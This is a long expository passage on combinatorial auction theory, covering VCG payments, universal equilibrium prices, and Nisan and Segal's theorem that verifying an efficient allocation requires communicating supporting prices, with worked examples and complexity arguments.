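Since winners pay what they bid, they may be tempted to hold back. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, a sealed-bid format named after three economists, removes this temptation. Let W be the best surplus with all bidders present and W₋ᵢ the best surplus without bidder i. The auctioneer chooses an efficient allocation from the reported valuations and charges bidder i

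W₋ᵢ − (W − vᵢ(Sᵢ)).

This payment is the surplus the other bidders lose because i takes part, and it leaves i with a utility of W − W₋ᵢ. Bidder i can't influence W₋ᵢ, so reporting truthfully is best whatever the others report. The rule is the earlier scheme of payments and participation fees, with W₋ᵢ as the fee.

In the AB market, bidder 1's VCG payment is 2, the price at which the auction above ended. Ausubel and Milgrom proved that if all bidders have substitutes valuations, the proxy auction always ends at the VCG payments, apart from the increment, and truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Milgrom (2000) showed in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* that straightforward bidding is also an approximate equilibrium when there are only two bidders.

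With more bidders and some complements, prices can rise too far. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with a large and a small licence in each of two regions, East and West:

| Bidder | Wants | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both small licences | 10 |
| 2 | Both large licences | 20 |
| 3 | Both large licences | 25 |
| 4 | Both eastern licences | 10 |
| 5 | Both western licences | 10 |

The efficient allocation serves bidders 1 and 3, and their VCG payments are 0 and 20. But early in the proxy auction, bidders 4 and 5 together can outbid whoever is bidding for the large licences, and bidder 1 raises its bid to help beat them. Later, competition between bidders 2 and 3 drives the price of the large licences to about 20. That price alone would have kept bidders 4 and 5 out, but bidder 1 can't withdraw its bid, so it would do better to hold back from the start. Lamy proved that changing the order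 in which prices rise can't solve this problem in general, as long as prices only rise and winners pay their final prices.

In other markets, no equilibrium prices equal the VCG payments. Suppose bidder 1 again values AB at 3, and two rivals value A alone and B alone at 4 each. The rivals should win, for a surplus of 8. If either rival were absent, the best surplus would be 4, so each one's VCG payment is 4 − (8 − 4) = 0. The seller gets nothing, even though bidder 1 would have paid 3. In any equilibrium, the rivals must pay at least 3 between them, since the seller would otherwise prefer to sell the pair to bidder 1.

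Prices of 1.50 for each rival and 3 for bidder 1's pair support the efficient allocation, but they aren't enough to calculate the VCG payments. *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction* (Parkes and Ungar, 2002) introduced the prices the auctioneer needs for that, which later work called universal equilibrium prices. They support an efficient allocation among all the bidders and, when any one bidder is removed, among those who remain. Prices equal to the bidders' values are always universal, but lower ones may be enough.

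Let R be the highest revenue available to the seller at universal prices, and R₋ᵢ the highest without bidder i. In any equilibrium, the surplus is the seller's revenue plus the bidders' utilities. Removing bidder i therefore reduces the best surplus by bidder i's utility plus R − R₋ᵢ, and the VCG payment is

pᵢ(Sᵢ) − (R − R₋ᵢ).

In the example, prices of 3 for A to the first rival, 3 for B to the second and 3 for the pair to bidder 1 are universal. At these prices the seller can earn at most 6 with all three bidders, and at most 3 if one rival is absent. Each rival therefore pays 3 − (6 − 3) = 0, and the auctioneer can calculate this without learning that the rivals value their items at 4. With the prices of 1.50, the same formula would make each rival pay 1.50, which is too much.

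Parkes and Ungar extended iBundle so that prices keep rising until they are universal, and then the winners receive discounts. Mishra and Parkes (2005), in *Ascending price Vickrey auctions for general valuations*, defined a wider class of such auctions, in which truthful bidding is a best response whenever the other bidders are truthful. Parkes recounts that Sven de Vries, James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra had proved that rising prices without discounts cannot always produce the VCG payments if even one bidder lacks a substitutes valuation. He also credits joint work with Sébastien Lahaie with proving that any auction that finds the VCG outcome must also determine universal prices, at least implicitly. Lahaie and Parkes, in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, used this connection to study how much more communication is needed to find the payments as well as the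 efficient allocation.

Lamy points out that once prices support the efficient allocation, a bidder's answers in the extra rounds affect only what other bidders pay. The bidder does equally well whether those answers are true or false, so one who dislikes revealing private information has a reason not to cooperate.

### How much bidders would have to reveal

These auctions let the auctioneer find an efficient allocation for any valuations without asking bidders for complete lists of values. Parkes illustrates this with a single item that three bidders value at 10, 8 and 6. If the first two bid the price up to just above 8, the auctioneer knows who should win and what the VCG payment is, and the third never has to bid. In the AB market, bidder 1 wins without revealing whether the pair is worth 3 or 300 to them.

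Ausubel and Milgrom discuss a planned American auction of twelve spectrum licences, which had 4,095 possible packages. Valuing one package could require a business plan, and they expected bidders to investigate only a few. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders have to guess which packages matter. With items A, B, C and D, for example, a bid for AB is of little use unless others bid for C and D. In an auction with several rounds, bidders can see what their rivals want and use that to decide which packages to investigate.

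In a laboratory study for the FCC, the firm Cybernomics compared an auction that allowed package bids with the simultaneous ascending auction. Ausubel and Milgrom report that efficiency in the simultaneous auction fell markedly as complementarities grew stronger, while efficiency in the package auction barely changed. The package auction took about three times as many rounds and raised less revenue. Ausubel and Milgrom caution that the experiment used a simple kind of complementarity, which made the best allocation relatively easy to compute.

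iBundle saves losing bidders much less communication than it saves winners. A straightforward bidder who wins nothing leaves only when uᵢ has fallen to about zero, and by then the bidder has offered close to full value for every bundle. This is easy for bidder 2, whose whole valuation is described by the number 2, but a loser with a complicated valuation must reveal nearly all of it. Stating prices for so many bundles can also take a great deal of communication.

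Blumrosen and Nisan later proved that auctions with rising prices need both personalised and bundle prices to be efficient for all valuations, so simpler prices would not have preserved the guarantee. The designers hoped that the right questions would let bidders reveal only a small part of their valuations, but Nisan and Segal proved that no procedure can achieve this in the worst case.

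## Nisan and Segal's theorem: efficient allocation requires supporting prices

Some researchers designed auctions that announce bundle prices. Others proposed procedures that ask bidders selected questions about their values and stop once the answers prove an allocation efficient, without computing any prices. Nisan and Segal proved that every procedure of the second kind still reveals supporting prices, which an outsider who knows the rules and hears the answers can work out.

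Nisan and Segal published the lower bound of 2^m − 1 numbers in *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems* (2002). A year later, they published the theorem on prices, which explains what those numbers are, in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Lindahl Prices* (2003). The 2006 article contains both results.

### Verification protocols

Both results use the verification protocols of Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter, in which an all-knowing announcer proposes an allocation and tries to prove that it is efficient. Such a protocol consists of a list of possible messages, an allocation for each message, and a rule that tells each bidder which messages to accept. A bidder's decision can depend only on that bidder's own valuation. The protocol must meet two requirements:

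- For every combination of valuations, there is at least one message that all bidders accept.
- Whenever all bidders accept a message, its allocation is efficient.

No real auctioneer has such an announcer, but the announcer only makes the task easier. Any auction that always finds an efficient allocation can be turned into a verification protocol:

1. The announcer works out everything the bidders would say in the auction and announces the complete record.
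2. Each bidder checks their own entries and accepts if they would have given those answers at those points.
3. If everyone accepts, this is the record the auction would have produced, so the allocation at its end is efficient.

The announcement is no longer than the original exchange. It can omit the auctioneer's questions, because they follow from the rules and the earlier answers. Any lower bound on the communication needed for verification therefore also applies to every auction with truthful bidders, however many rounds it has and whatever the auctioneer asks.

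Early rounds help a real auctioneer learn which bundles matter. The announcer knows this from the start but still has to prove the result.

### Why consistent valuations form a product set

For a given message, let Cᵢ be the set of valuations with which bidder i accepts it. A combination of valuations is consistent with the message when every bidder accepts it, so the consistent combinations form the product set C₁ × … × Cₙ, which contains every combination that takes one valuation from each Cᵢ.

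An auction of one item to two bidders shows why this matters. Suppose the bidders accept the same message when both value the item at 4 and when both value it at 6. Each bidder then accepts it with either value, so both must accept it when one values the item at 4 and the other at 6, whichever bidder has the higher value. But the message names only one winner, who has the lower value in one of these two cases.

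The two ties therefore need different messages, even though giving the item to either bidder is efficient in both. If values can be any real numbers, a tie can occur at every number, so the protocol must communicate at least one real number. One is enough, because a price between the two values proves who should win.

The announcer could avoid almost all of this communication if bidders knew each other's values. The message "bidder 1 values the item more" takes one bit, but neither bidder can check it knowing only their own value.

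### From a message to prices

Suppose that all bidders accept a message that gives them the bundles S₁, …, Sₙ. The outsider can work out the sets C₁, …, Cₙ from the rules, and can then set a price for each bidder i and bundle T:

pᵢ(T) = the largest value of vᵢ(T) − vᵢ(Sᵢ) for any valuation vᵢ in Cᵢ.

This price is the largest amount by which T's value to bidder i could exceed Sᵢ's, given the message. If there is no largest amount, the price is the smallest number that the difference never exceeds. The price of Sᵢ is zero, so the other prices are relative to it and some may be negative.

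These prices meet both conditions for an equilibrium:

- **Bidders' choice.** For every valuation in Cᵢ, the price pᵢ(T) is at least vᵢ(T) − vᵢ(Sᵢ). Since pᵢ(Sᵢ) = 0, this means that vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(T) − pᵢ(T), so no bidder prefers another bundle.
- **Seller's revenue.** For any other allocation T₁, …, Tₙ, the revenue Σ pᵢ(Tᵢ) is a sum of separate maxima, one for each bidder. Because the consistent valuations form a product set, the valuations that produce these maxima can all occur together. In that case the revenue equals Σ vᵢ(Tᵢ) − Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ). The message proves that S₁, …, Sₙ is efficient in this case too, so the difference is at most zero, which is the revenue from S₁, …, Sₙ.

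The same prices support the allocation for every combination of valuations consistent with the message, so the outsider doesn't need to know which combination is true.

The outsider can make the empty bundle free by subtracting its price from every price on the bidder's list, which affects neither condition. The price of a winner's bundle is then the lowest value it could have for the winner, given the message. For a bidder who wins nothing, the price of each bundle is the highest value it could have for that bidder, given the message.

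Consider again the market in which bidder 1 values A and B together at 3 and each item alone at 0, while bidder 2 values any non-empty bundle at 2. A procedure might establish the following facts with yes-or-no questions:

- The pair is worth at least 2.50 to bidder 1, and a single item is worth nothing.
- No bundle is worth more than 2.20 to bidder 2.

These facts prove that bidder 1 should get both items, since any other allocation yields at most 2.20. They also give supporting prices. Bidder 1's price is 2.50 for the pair and zero for a single item, and bidder 2's price is 2.20 for every non-empty bundle. At these prices, bidder 1 is willing to buy the pair, bidder 2 buys nothing, and the seller earns 2.50, the most possible.

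Together with the First Welfare Theorem, Nisan and Segal's theorem shows that proving an allocation efficient is equivalent to announcing prices that support it. The minimum communication needed to verify an efficient allocation is therefore the amount needed to announce the allocation and its supporting prices, where the prices come from the smallest set of price lists that contains supporting prices whatever the bidders' valuations.

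The proof assumes that bidders are truthful, so the result does not depend on incentives. The prices are needed to establish whether the allocation is efficient, even when nobody has to be persuaded to accept it.

### The Second Welfare Theorem and Parkes's certificates

The Second Welfare Theorem had already established that every efficient allocation has supporting prices. With personalised bundle prices, the bidders' own values always work as prices. But someone who knows all those values can allocate the items directly, without prices. Nisan and Segal's theorem applies to an outsider who knows only what the procedure has revealed, which may be a small part of the valuations.

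In *Price-Based Information Certificates for Minimal-Revelation Combinatorial Auctions*, Parkes (2002) proved nearly the same result. An information certificate is partial information about bidders' preferences that is enough to establish the outcome. Parkes used linear programming duality to prove that certificates based on prices are necessary and sufficient for an efficient allocation. The proof covers only procedures in which bidders describe their preferences in a particular restricted language, whereas Nisan and Segal's proof allows any messages, including ones that don't resemble statements about values or prices. Lahaie and Parkes describe the two results as independent and Parkes's model as slightly more restricted.

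### Counting the prices

The theorem doesn't show by itself that much communication is necessary, because some long price lists have short descriptions. Bidder 2's prices in the AB market, for example, can be described by a single number. Examples in which no item prices clear the market don't show this either, because, as Lahaie and Parkes point out, a procedure could have a short code for each one. A lower bound requires a large collection of cases that all need different messages.

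In the auction of a single item, the ties formed such a collection. For m items, Nisan and Segal construct ties between two bidders in which every way of dividing the items is equally good. If bidder 1 has valuation v, bidder 2 has the dual valuation

v*(S) = v(all) − v(all except S),

where "all" is the full set of items. This is what bidder 1 would lose by giving up S from the full set. If bidder 1 gets the bundle T and bidder 2 gets the rest, the surplus is

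v(T) + v*(all except T) = v(T) + v(all) − v(T) = v(all),

whatever T is. The dual is itself a valid valuation, since the empty bundle is worth nothing and adding an item never lowers a bundle's value.

With two items, suppose bidder 1's valuation v is 3 for A, 1 for B and 5 for the pair. The dual valuation is then 5 − 1 = 4 for A, 5 − 3 = 2 for B and 5 for the pair. A second valuation v′ is the same as v except that A is worth 2, so its dual is 4 for A, 3 for B and 5 for the pair. If the two ties led to the same message, the bidders would also accept that message in the two crossed cases, where bidder 1's valuation comes from one tie and bidder 2's from the other. The table gives the surplus in each case.

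| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | v and v* | v′ and v′* | v and v′* | v′ and v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | B | 5 | 5 | **6** | **4** |
| B | A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing | Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When bidder 1 has v and bidder 2 has v′*, the only efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2. When bidder 1 has v′ and bidder 2 has v*, that allocation is worse than all the others in the table. No allocation is efficient in both cases, so the two ties need different messages.

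The same argument works for any two different valuations v and w and any number of items:

1. Suppose that the tie between v and v* and the tie between w and w* share a message, which gives bidder 1 the bundle S and bidder 2 the rest. (Any unsold items can go to bidder 2 without lowering the surplus.)
2. Both bidders also accept the message when bidder 1 has v and bidder 2 has w*. If bidder 1 gets T, the surplus is then w(all) + v(T) − w(T). Since S is efficient, it must be a bundle for which v(T) − w(T) is as high as possible.
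3. They also accept it when bidder 1 has w and bidder 2 has v*. The surplus is then v(all) − (v(T) − w(T)), so S must also be a bundle for which v(T) − w(T) is as low as possible.
4. The difference is therefore the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so v and w are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

In computer science, a fooling set is a collection of cases that all need different messages. Here it contains one case for every possible valuation of bidder 1, so a protocol needs at least as many messages as there are valuations. Since a valuation consists of 2^m − 1 independent numbers, the protocol must be able to communicate that many numbers, which is over a billion with 30 items.

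In the tie between v and v*, every allocation has the same surplus, so the two equilibrium conditions can hold only if both bidders and the seller are indifferent between all allocations. If the empty bundle is free, bidder 1's prices must therefore equal v. In the first tie of the example, the only supporting prices for bidder 1 are 3 for A, 1 for B and 5 for the pair. For every list of bundle prices that never falls when an item is added, there is thus a pair of bidders for whom only that list works, so every protocol must be able to produce all such lists.

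The bound is based on cases in which the auctioneer could choose any allocation, but a procedure that treats these cases alike will make mistakes in the crossed cases, where the choice matters. The ties don't have to be exact. Nisan and Segal point out in the 2003 version that if the valuations nearly tie, the supporting prices are still almost fully determined, so cases that differ enough still need different prices.

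### The bound in bits

When values are whole numbers, the same argument gives a minimum number of bits. Suppose m is even, and a bundle is worth 0 if it has fewer than half of the m items and 1 if it has more than half. Each bundle with exactly half of the items can be worth either 0 or 1, independently of the others, because none of these bundles contains another. If there are K such bundles, there are 2^K valuations. Each valuation needs its own message, so some message must be at least K bits long.

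The table compares two ways of sending K bits. Nisan and Segal assume a typist who enters 200 characters a minute, at 8 bits each.

| Items | Minimum bits (K) | Typing | Connection at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184,756 | 1.9 hours | 0.002 seconds |
| 30 | 155,117,520 | 67 days | 1.6 seconds |
| 40 | 137,846,528,820 | 164 years | 23 minutes |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10^17 | 141 million years | 37 years |

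At 40 items, producing the data is again the harder part, since a bidder would have to judge almost 138 billion bundles. More precise values add to the total. If values can be any whole number from 0 to R, each of the K bundles accounts for log₂(R + 1) bits instead of one.

### Ruling out compressed numbers

Counting real numbers is meaningful only if a protocol can't pack several of them into one, for example by interleaving their digits. To prevent this, the 2002 version imposes a continuity condition, as earlier economists did, but the condition also rules out some ordinary messages about who gets which item.

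The 2006 article instead measures the distance between messages by what they mean. Two messages are close if every combination of valuations consistent with one is close to some combination consistent with the other. An encoding of messages as real numbers is legitimate only if an error in the numbers shifts the message by at most a fixed multiple of that error. Interleaving digits fails this test because an arbitrarily small error can turn a run of nines into zeros and change one of the original numbers by almost 1.

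Nisan and Segal then prove a limit on how close the messages for different ties can be. With two bidders, if the messages for two ties are a distance d apart, no bundle's value differs by more than 4d between the ties. The messages therefore need at least as many dimensions as the valuations, so no legitimate encoding can use fewer than 2^m − 1 numbers. The allocation is discrete and doesn't add to the count, so this version of the theorem needs no restriction on messages about who gets what.

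### How much communication is enough

For two bidders, the bound is exact. Bidder 1 can report all 2^m − 1 values, after which bidder 2 knows enough to name an efficient allocation. The report also determines supporting prices: bidder 1 faces prices equal to v₁, and bidder 2 faces prices equal to the dual of v₁, which is what bidder 1 would lose by giving up each bundle. Bidder 2 maximizes total surplus by choosing the most profitable bundle at those prices.

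In the AB market, bidder 1 would lose 3 by giving up either item or both, so bidder 2 faces a price of 3 for every non-empty bundle. Each bundle is worth only 2 to bidder 2, who therefore leaves both items to bidder 1. In the worst case, any procedure for two bidders requires communicating at least as many numbers as this one.

With more than two bidders, the lower bound still holds, because all but two of them might value every bundle at zero. The simple procedure needs (n − 1)(2^m − 1) numbers, since every bidder except the last reports a full valuation. The exact requirement lies between these two bounds, and Nisan and Segal left it open.

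Ties among three bidders don't close the gap. Suppose three bidders' valuations make every allocation equally good. Moving a bundle R from bidder 3 to bidder 1 then never changes the surplus, so R must add v₃(R) to bidder 1's value whatever else bidder 1 holds. Bidder 1's valuation is therefore additive, and by the same reasoning all three bidders have the same valuation. Describing such a tie takes only m numbers, far fewer than the 2^m − 1 needed for a tie between two bidders.

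The upper bound isn't exact either. Nisan and Segal credit Moshe Babaioff with an improvement for auctions with more bidders than items. With m items, at most m bidders can win anything. If at least m others value a bundle more than its winner does, one of them has won nothing and should have the bundle instead. The announcer therefore needs to give only the m highest values for each bundle and the names of the bidders who hold them, or m(2^m − 1) numbers. With 10 items and 100 bidders, this reduces the upper bound from 101,277 numbers to 10,230, while the lower bound is 1,023. Both bounds are still exponential in m.

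### Budget sets and other social goals

The theorem on prices can also be stated without money. In the 2003 version, an announcer proposes an outcome and gives each participant a budget set, the alternatives that participant may choose from. The budget sets support the outcome if no participant prefers anything in their own set to the outcome and every feasible alternative is in at least one participant's set. The outcome is then weakly Pareto efficient, meaning no feasible alternative would make everyone better off.

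Any message that proves an outcome weakly Pareto efficient reveals supporting budget sets. Each participant's set contains every alternative that the message shows they don't prefer to the outcome. If some alternative were in nobody's set, each participant might prefer it to the outcome. Because the preference profiles consistent with the message form a product set, all participants might prefer it at once, and the message would not prove the outcome efficient.

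Ilya Segal extended this approach to other social goals in 2007. According to *Nash implementation with little communication* (Segal 2010), the amount of communication needed to verify that an outcome meets one of these goals is the size of the space of the least informative budget sets that can prove it. Larger budget sets reveal more about preferences, because each added alternative is another that the participant is known not to prefer to the outcome. To communicate as little as possible, an announcer therefore uses sets only as large as the proof requires.

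Segal's analysis also applies to stable matching, for example between workers and firms. A matching is stable if no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their current partners. With n participants on each side, the analysis implies that finding a stable matching can take on the order of n² yes-or-no questions, as *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (2014) explains. This is far fewer than an auction may need, because the budget sets in matching contain single partners rather than bundles.

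The result depends on which information is private. *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) gives a protocol that verifies a stable matching with only n bits, up to logarithmic factors, when everyone already knows how the institutions rank their applicants. Announcing the matching is enough, because each applicant can then check alone whether an institution they prefer has accepted someone it ranks below them.

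### Communication and computational hardness

The bound on communication differs from the better-known result that choosing the best combination of bids is NP-hard. That result concerns how computing time grows with the length of the bids once the auctioneer has them. If each bidder wants only one particular bundle, for example, everyone can report a full valuation by naming that bundle and its value. This takes little communication, but finding the best allocation is still NP-hard.

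The communication bound holds however much computing power the participants have, so it doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. It also gives a minimum amount of communication for each number of items. NP-hardness, by contrast, describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't imply that an auction with 40 items is hard to solve.

A lower bound on communication limits algorithms that learn about valuations by asking questions, because each answer contains a limited amount of information. With 40 items, an answer that names a bundle takes 40 bits. Two bidders may need to send almost 138 billion bits, so some cases require more than 3.4 billion such answers, however the algorithm chooses its questions.

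Nisan and Segal argued in 2006 that communication was a more serious obstacle than computation in practice. Programs could already find the best allocation for hundreds of items and thousands of bids, and come close to it for thousands of items. But no simulation of procedures for questioning bidders had handled more than about a dozen items. An auctioneer can also shift some of the computation to the bidders by asking them to suggest good allocations, but all communication still has to go through the auctioneer.

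## Why no short price list can guarantee an equilibrium

The AB market has no item-price equilibrium. Slightly longer price lists, such as item prices with discounts for certain pairs, can't guarantee an equilibrium either. An equilibrium proves that its allocation is efficient, so if a short price list could always support one, verifying efficiency would take little communication, which Nisan and Segal's lower bound rules out.

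Take any pricing format, and let B be the number of bits in its longest price list.

1. Suppose that every combination of valuations has an equilibrium in this format.
2. An all-knowing announcer can then always state equilibrium prices and the allocation.
3. Since equilibrium prices prove an allocation efficient, these announcements form a verification protocol, which takes B bits for the prices and about m log₂(n + 1) bits for the allocation.
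4. Every verification protocol needs at least K bits, where K is the number of bundles that contain exactly half of the items. So B can't be smaller than K minus the few bits for the allocation.

If B is smaller than that, some combination of valuations has no equilibrium in the format. Since K grows exponentially with m, this happens to every format with polynomially long price lists once m is large enough. The argument depends only on the list's length, so it applies whether the list contains numbers, formulas or a program that calculates prices.

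The table applies the argument to 40 items, at 250 bits per number.

| What the list prices | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each item | 40 | 10,000 |
| Each item, with a discount for each quantity | 80 | 20,000 |
| Each item and each pair | 820 | 205,000 |
| Each bundle of up to five items, with a fixed rule for larger ones | 760,098 | 190 million |
| *Minimum for a guarantee* | | *138 billion* |

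With two bidders, personalised prices double these figures and the allocation adds at most 64 bits, so all four formats remain far too short.

A long price list isn't always enough either. Anonymous prices for every bundle of 40 items include more than a trillion numbers, but no anonymous bundle prices clear a market like AB.

### How many digits a price needs

Prices can be any real numbers, so an announcement of item prices might not be short if some markets cleared only at prices with endless decimals.

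Whole-number values don't guarantee whole-number prices. Suppose there are six items, A to F, and six bidders who each want one pair: AB, BC, AC, DE, EF or DF. Each values that pair at 1, and a seventh bidder values all six items together at 3. The seventh bidder should win, since at most two of the pairs can be sold at once, for a total value of 2. For the other bidders to buy nothing, each pair must cost at least 1, so A, B and C must cost at least 1.50 in total, and so must D, E and F. The seventh bidder will pay no more than 3, so the only equilibrium price for every item is 0.50.

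*Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015) proves that whenever equilibrium prices exist, some of them can be written as fractions of polynomial length. The equilibrium item prices of a market form a region with flat sides, and its corners solve linear equations with whole-number coefficients. If all values are whole numbers and there is one unit of each of m items, the prices at a corner are fractions with denominators of at most m^m.

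For m = 40, a number up to m^m takes 213 bits. The prices at a corner can share a denominator, and if values are 0 or 1, no equilibrium price needs to exceed 1. One denominator and 40 numerators then take at most 41 × 213 = 8,733 bits, so 10,000 bits is more than enough. With substitutes valuations, whole-number prices are always enough.

For other formats, Nisan and Segal's bound counts real numbers, however many digits each one has. A format with fewer than 2^m − 1 numbers can't guarantee an equilibrium, as long as small changes in the numbers cause only small changes in the prices.

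### Diminishing returns are not enough

An auctioneer may know that bidders' valuations are submodular, meaning that an extra item adds less value the more items a bidder already has. Nisan and Segal proved that efficiency still requires exponential communication in this case, so no short format guarantees an equilibrium either.

Three bidders are enough to show that item prices cannot guarantee an equilibrium. The first is the operator who needs 20 units of capacity and can get them from either two small licences or one large one.

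| Bidder | One small licence | Both small licences | Large licence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The maximum surplus is 30. One way to achieve it is to give both small licences to bidder 1 and the large one to bidder 3. Bidder 2 will then accept getting nothing only if each small licence costs at least 10, which leaves bidder 1 with no gain. But bidder 3 will pay at most 10 for the large licence, and at that price or less bidder 1 would gain at least 10 by buying it instead. So no item prices support this allocation. Since equilibrium prices must support every efficient allocation, no item-price equilibrium exists.

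Gul and Stacchetti's theorem already implied that some markets with submodular valuations have no equilibrium with one price per item, since bidders who want only one item have submodular valuations. The communication bound shows that more complex prices also cannot guarantee an equilibrium unless their description is exponentially long.

The lower bound does not extend to substitutes valuations, even though, as Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen observe, these valuations have no short general description. The bound came from ties between a valuation and its dual, which measures what a bidder loses by giving items up. When returns diminish, a bidder loses little by giving up one item and more with each further item, so the dual has increasing returns. The dual of a substitutes valuation is therefore a substitutes valuation only if both are additive. Additive valuations take m numbers to describe,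 so the ties show only that m numbers are necessary, and item prices achieve this minimum.

When all items are identical and bidders have diminishing returns, one price per unit clears the market. Without diminishing returns, one price per unit can fail. It fails in the AB market, where the items count as identical because neither bidder distinguishes A from B. Nisan and Segal's bound for identical items without diminishing returns is m numbers, as many as one bidder needs to state a value for every quantity.

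### The argument from computing time

The communication bound has no force when valuations are short enough to send in full. Consider bidders who can use at most two items and have a value for each pair. With 40 items, 780 numbers describe such a valuation. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen showed that prices can still fail in these markets, by replacing the length of a proof with the time needed to check it. They compare three problems:

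- **Demand.** Given prices and one bidder's valuation, find the bundle with the highest utility.
- **Revenue.** Given the prices, find the allocation that earns the seller the most.
- **Surplus.** Given all the valuations, find the allocation with the highest surplus.

If every market in a class has an item-price equilibrium, the linear program that detects equilibria can be used to turn a fast method for the demand problem into a fast method for maximising surplus. So if the demand problem is easy to solve and maximising surplus is NP-hard, some market in the class has no item-price equilibrium, unless P = NP.

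For other formats, the argument is similar to the communication argument. Suppose someone wants to prove that no allocation has a surplus of 100 or more. If every market has an equilibrium in the format, they can present an equilibrium whose surplus is below 100. A computer then checks it by solving the demand problem for each bidder and the revenue problem for the seller. By the First Welfare Theorem, no allocation has a higher surplus than this equilibrium.

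This proof is short and quick to check if valuations and prices have short descriptions and the demand and revenue problems are easy. But if the surplus problem is NP-hard, such proofs would imply that NP = coNP, meaning that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem have short, checkable proofs, the "no" answers do too. Most researchers believe this is false, but nobody has proved it.

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen apply this result to anonymous prices made up of a charge for each item and surcharges for chosen combinations. The revenue problem is trivial under such prices, because selling everything to one buyer collects every surcharge. For bidders who want pairs of items, the demand problem is easy but the surplus problem is NP-hard, so unless NP = coNP, some markets have no market-clearing prices of this form.

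In a model by Ning Sun and Zaifu Yang, each buyer wants at most one table and one chair, which complement each other, and an item-price equilibrium always exists. With a third category of complementary items, even surcharges can't guarantee an equilibrium.

With personalised prices for pairs, by contrast, an equilibrium always exists when bidders want pairs, because the seller can set each bidder's prices equal to that bidder's values. The list is short, but maximising revenue at these prices is the same problem as maximising surplus, which is NP-hard. The communication model allows unlimited computing time, so it ignores the time needed to check that revenue is maximised. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen count a format as useful only if the participants can check its equilibria quickly.

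Roughgarden's Barbados lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), explain that an explicit example of a market without an equilibrium can remove the need to assume an unproved conjecture about computers. A proof of NP-hardness usually suggests where to look for such an example. The market with three licences is one for additive valuations with a cap.

The argument also helps explain why economists have found so few extensions of item-price equilibrium. A useful price format would have to be short and easy to check, and it would have to guarantee an equilibrium in markets where item prices don't. An equilibrium would then be a short proof that a given surplus is possible and that no higher one is. Problems with short proofs of both kinds usually have fast algorithms. But in every natural case that Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen know of, a fast algorithm for maximizing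 surplus exists only where the usual linear program also works, and item prices are already enough there. The only exception they give is a contrived market with two bidders whose valuations satisfy the substitutes condition except that two special items may be worthless apart.

In *Complexity-Theoretic Barriers in Economics*, Roughgarden asks whether similar arguments apply where money is absent, as in college admissions or kidney exchange.

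### Small demands and near-equilibria

Later work extends the hardness results to simpler bidders. *Walrasian Equilibria in Markets with Small Demands* (Deligkas, Melissourgos and Spirakis, 2020) studies bidders who can use at most k items. If k = 1, an item-price equilibrium always exists. If k = 2, deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even for XOS valuations, which include all submodular ones. (An XOS valuation gives each bundle the highest value that any of several additive valuations assigns to it.) For additive valuations with a cap, the paper proves hardness at k = 3 and leaves k = 2 open. With k fixed, all these valuations have short descriptions, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

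An auctioneer might settle for prices that almost work. *Minimal Regret Walrasian Equilibria for Combinatorial Markets* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2025) measures bidders' dissatisfaction by total regret, the sum of what they could gain by switching to their best bundles. Unsold items must still have a price of zero. In the market with three licences, prices of 5 for each small licence and 10 for the large one leave only bidder 2 dissatisfied, with a regret of 5. No item prices can do better because, as in the AB market, the smallest possible total regret is the surplus that dividing the items would add, here 35 − 30 = 5.

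Duguet and colleagues extend Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen's argument to near-equilibria. Suppose that it is NP-hard even to estimate the best surplus to within a fraction ε. Then, unless P = NP, in some market every choice of item prices and allocation has a total regret of more than ε times the fractional optimum. Settling for a near-equilibrium therefore doesn't always solve the problem. But regret can be positive even when no surplus is lost. In the market with three licences, the allocation is efficient, but bidder 2 would still like to buy something else.

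### Three different failures

When prices fail to guide an auction to an efficient allocation, any of three things may have gone wrong.

**No equilibrium exists in the chosen format.** For item prices, Gul and Stacchetti's theorem shows for which classes of valuations an equilibrium may not exist, and Bikhchandani and Mamer's linear program tests whether a particular market has one. The communication bound shows that every short format lacks an equilibrium in some market, and the argument from computing time extends this result to many markets with simple valuations.

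These results don't show how often equilibria are missing. With 40 items, the lower bound rests on 2^K ties, each of which needs its own announcement. There are at most 2^10,064 announcements of 10,064 bits, so almost none of the ties has an equilibrium that can be announced in that many bits. But each tie pairs a valuation of bidder 1 with only one of bidder 2's 2^K possible valuations, so the ties are a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. Nisan and Segal compare their result to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting, which also doesn't make all real institutions useless. They think anyone who proposes an auction should work out which valuations it performs well for.

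They do not show how much surplus is lost, either. Feldman and colleagues showed that selling items in packages can always secure at least half of the maximum surplus. They also showed that if the auctioneer must instead use item prices that satisfy every bidder, the surplus for some XOS valuations is only on the order of 1/m of the maximum, even if items may be left unsold at positive prices.

**An equilibrium exists, but its prices are too long to communicate.** Personalised bundle prices always have an equilibrium, so under Nisan and Segal's theorem their only obstacle is length. Length isn't a problem in every market, since some long price lists have short descriptions. But when any valuations are possible, restricting prices to a format that is always short enough to announce will leave some markets with no equilibrium in that format.

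An auction can stop without finding an equilibrium even when a short list of prices would support one. In Sherstyuk's example, item prices of 38 and 20 would have cleared the market, but the price of B rose too far and could not come down. The auction's rules caused this failure, so theorems about whether an equilibrium exists don't explain it.

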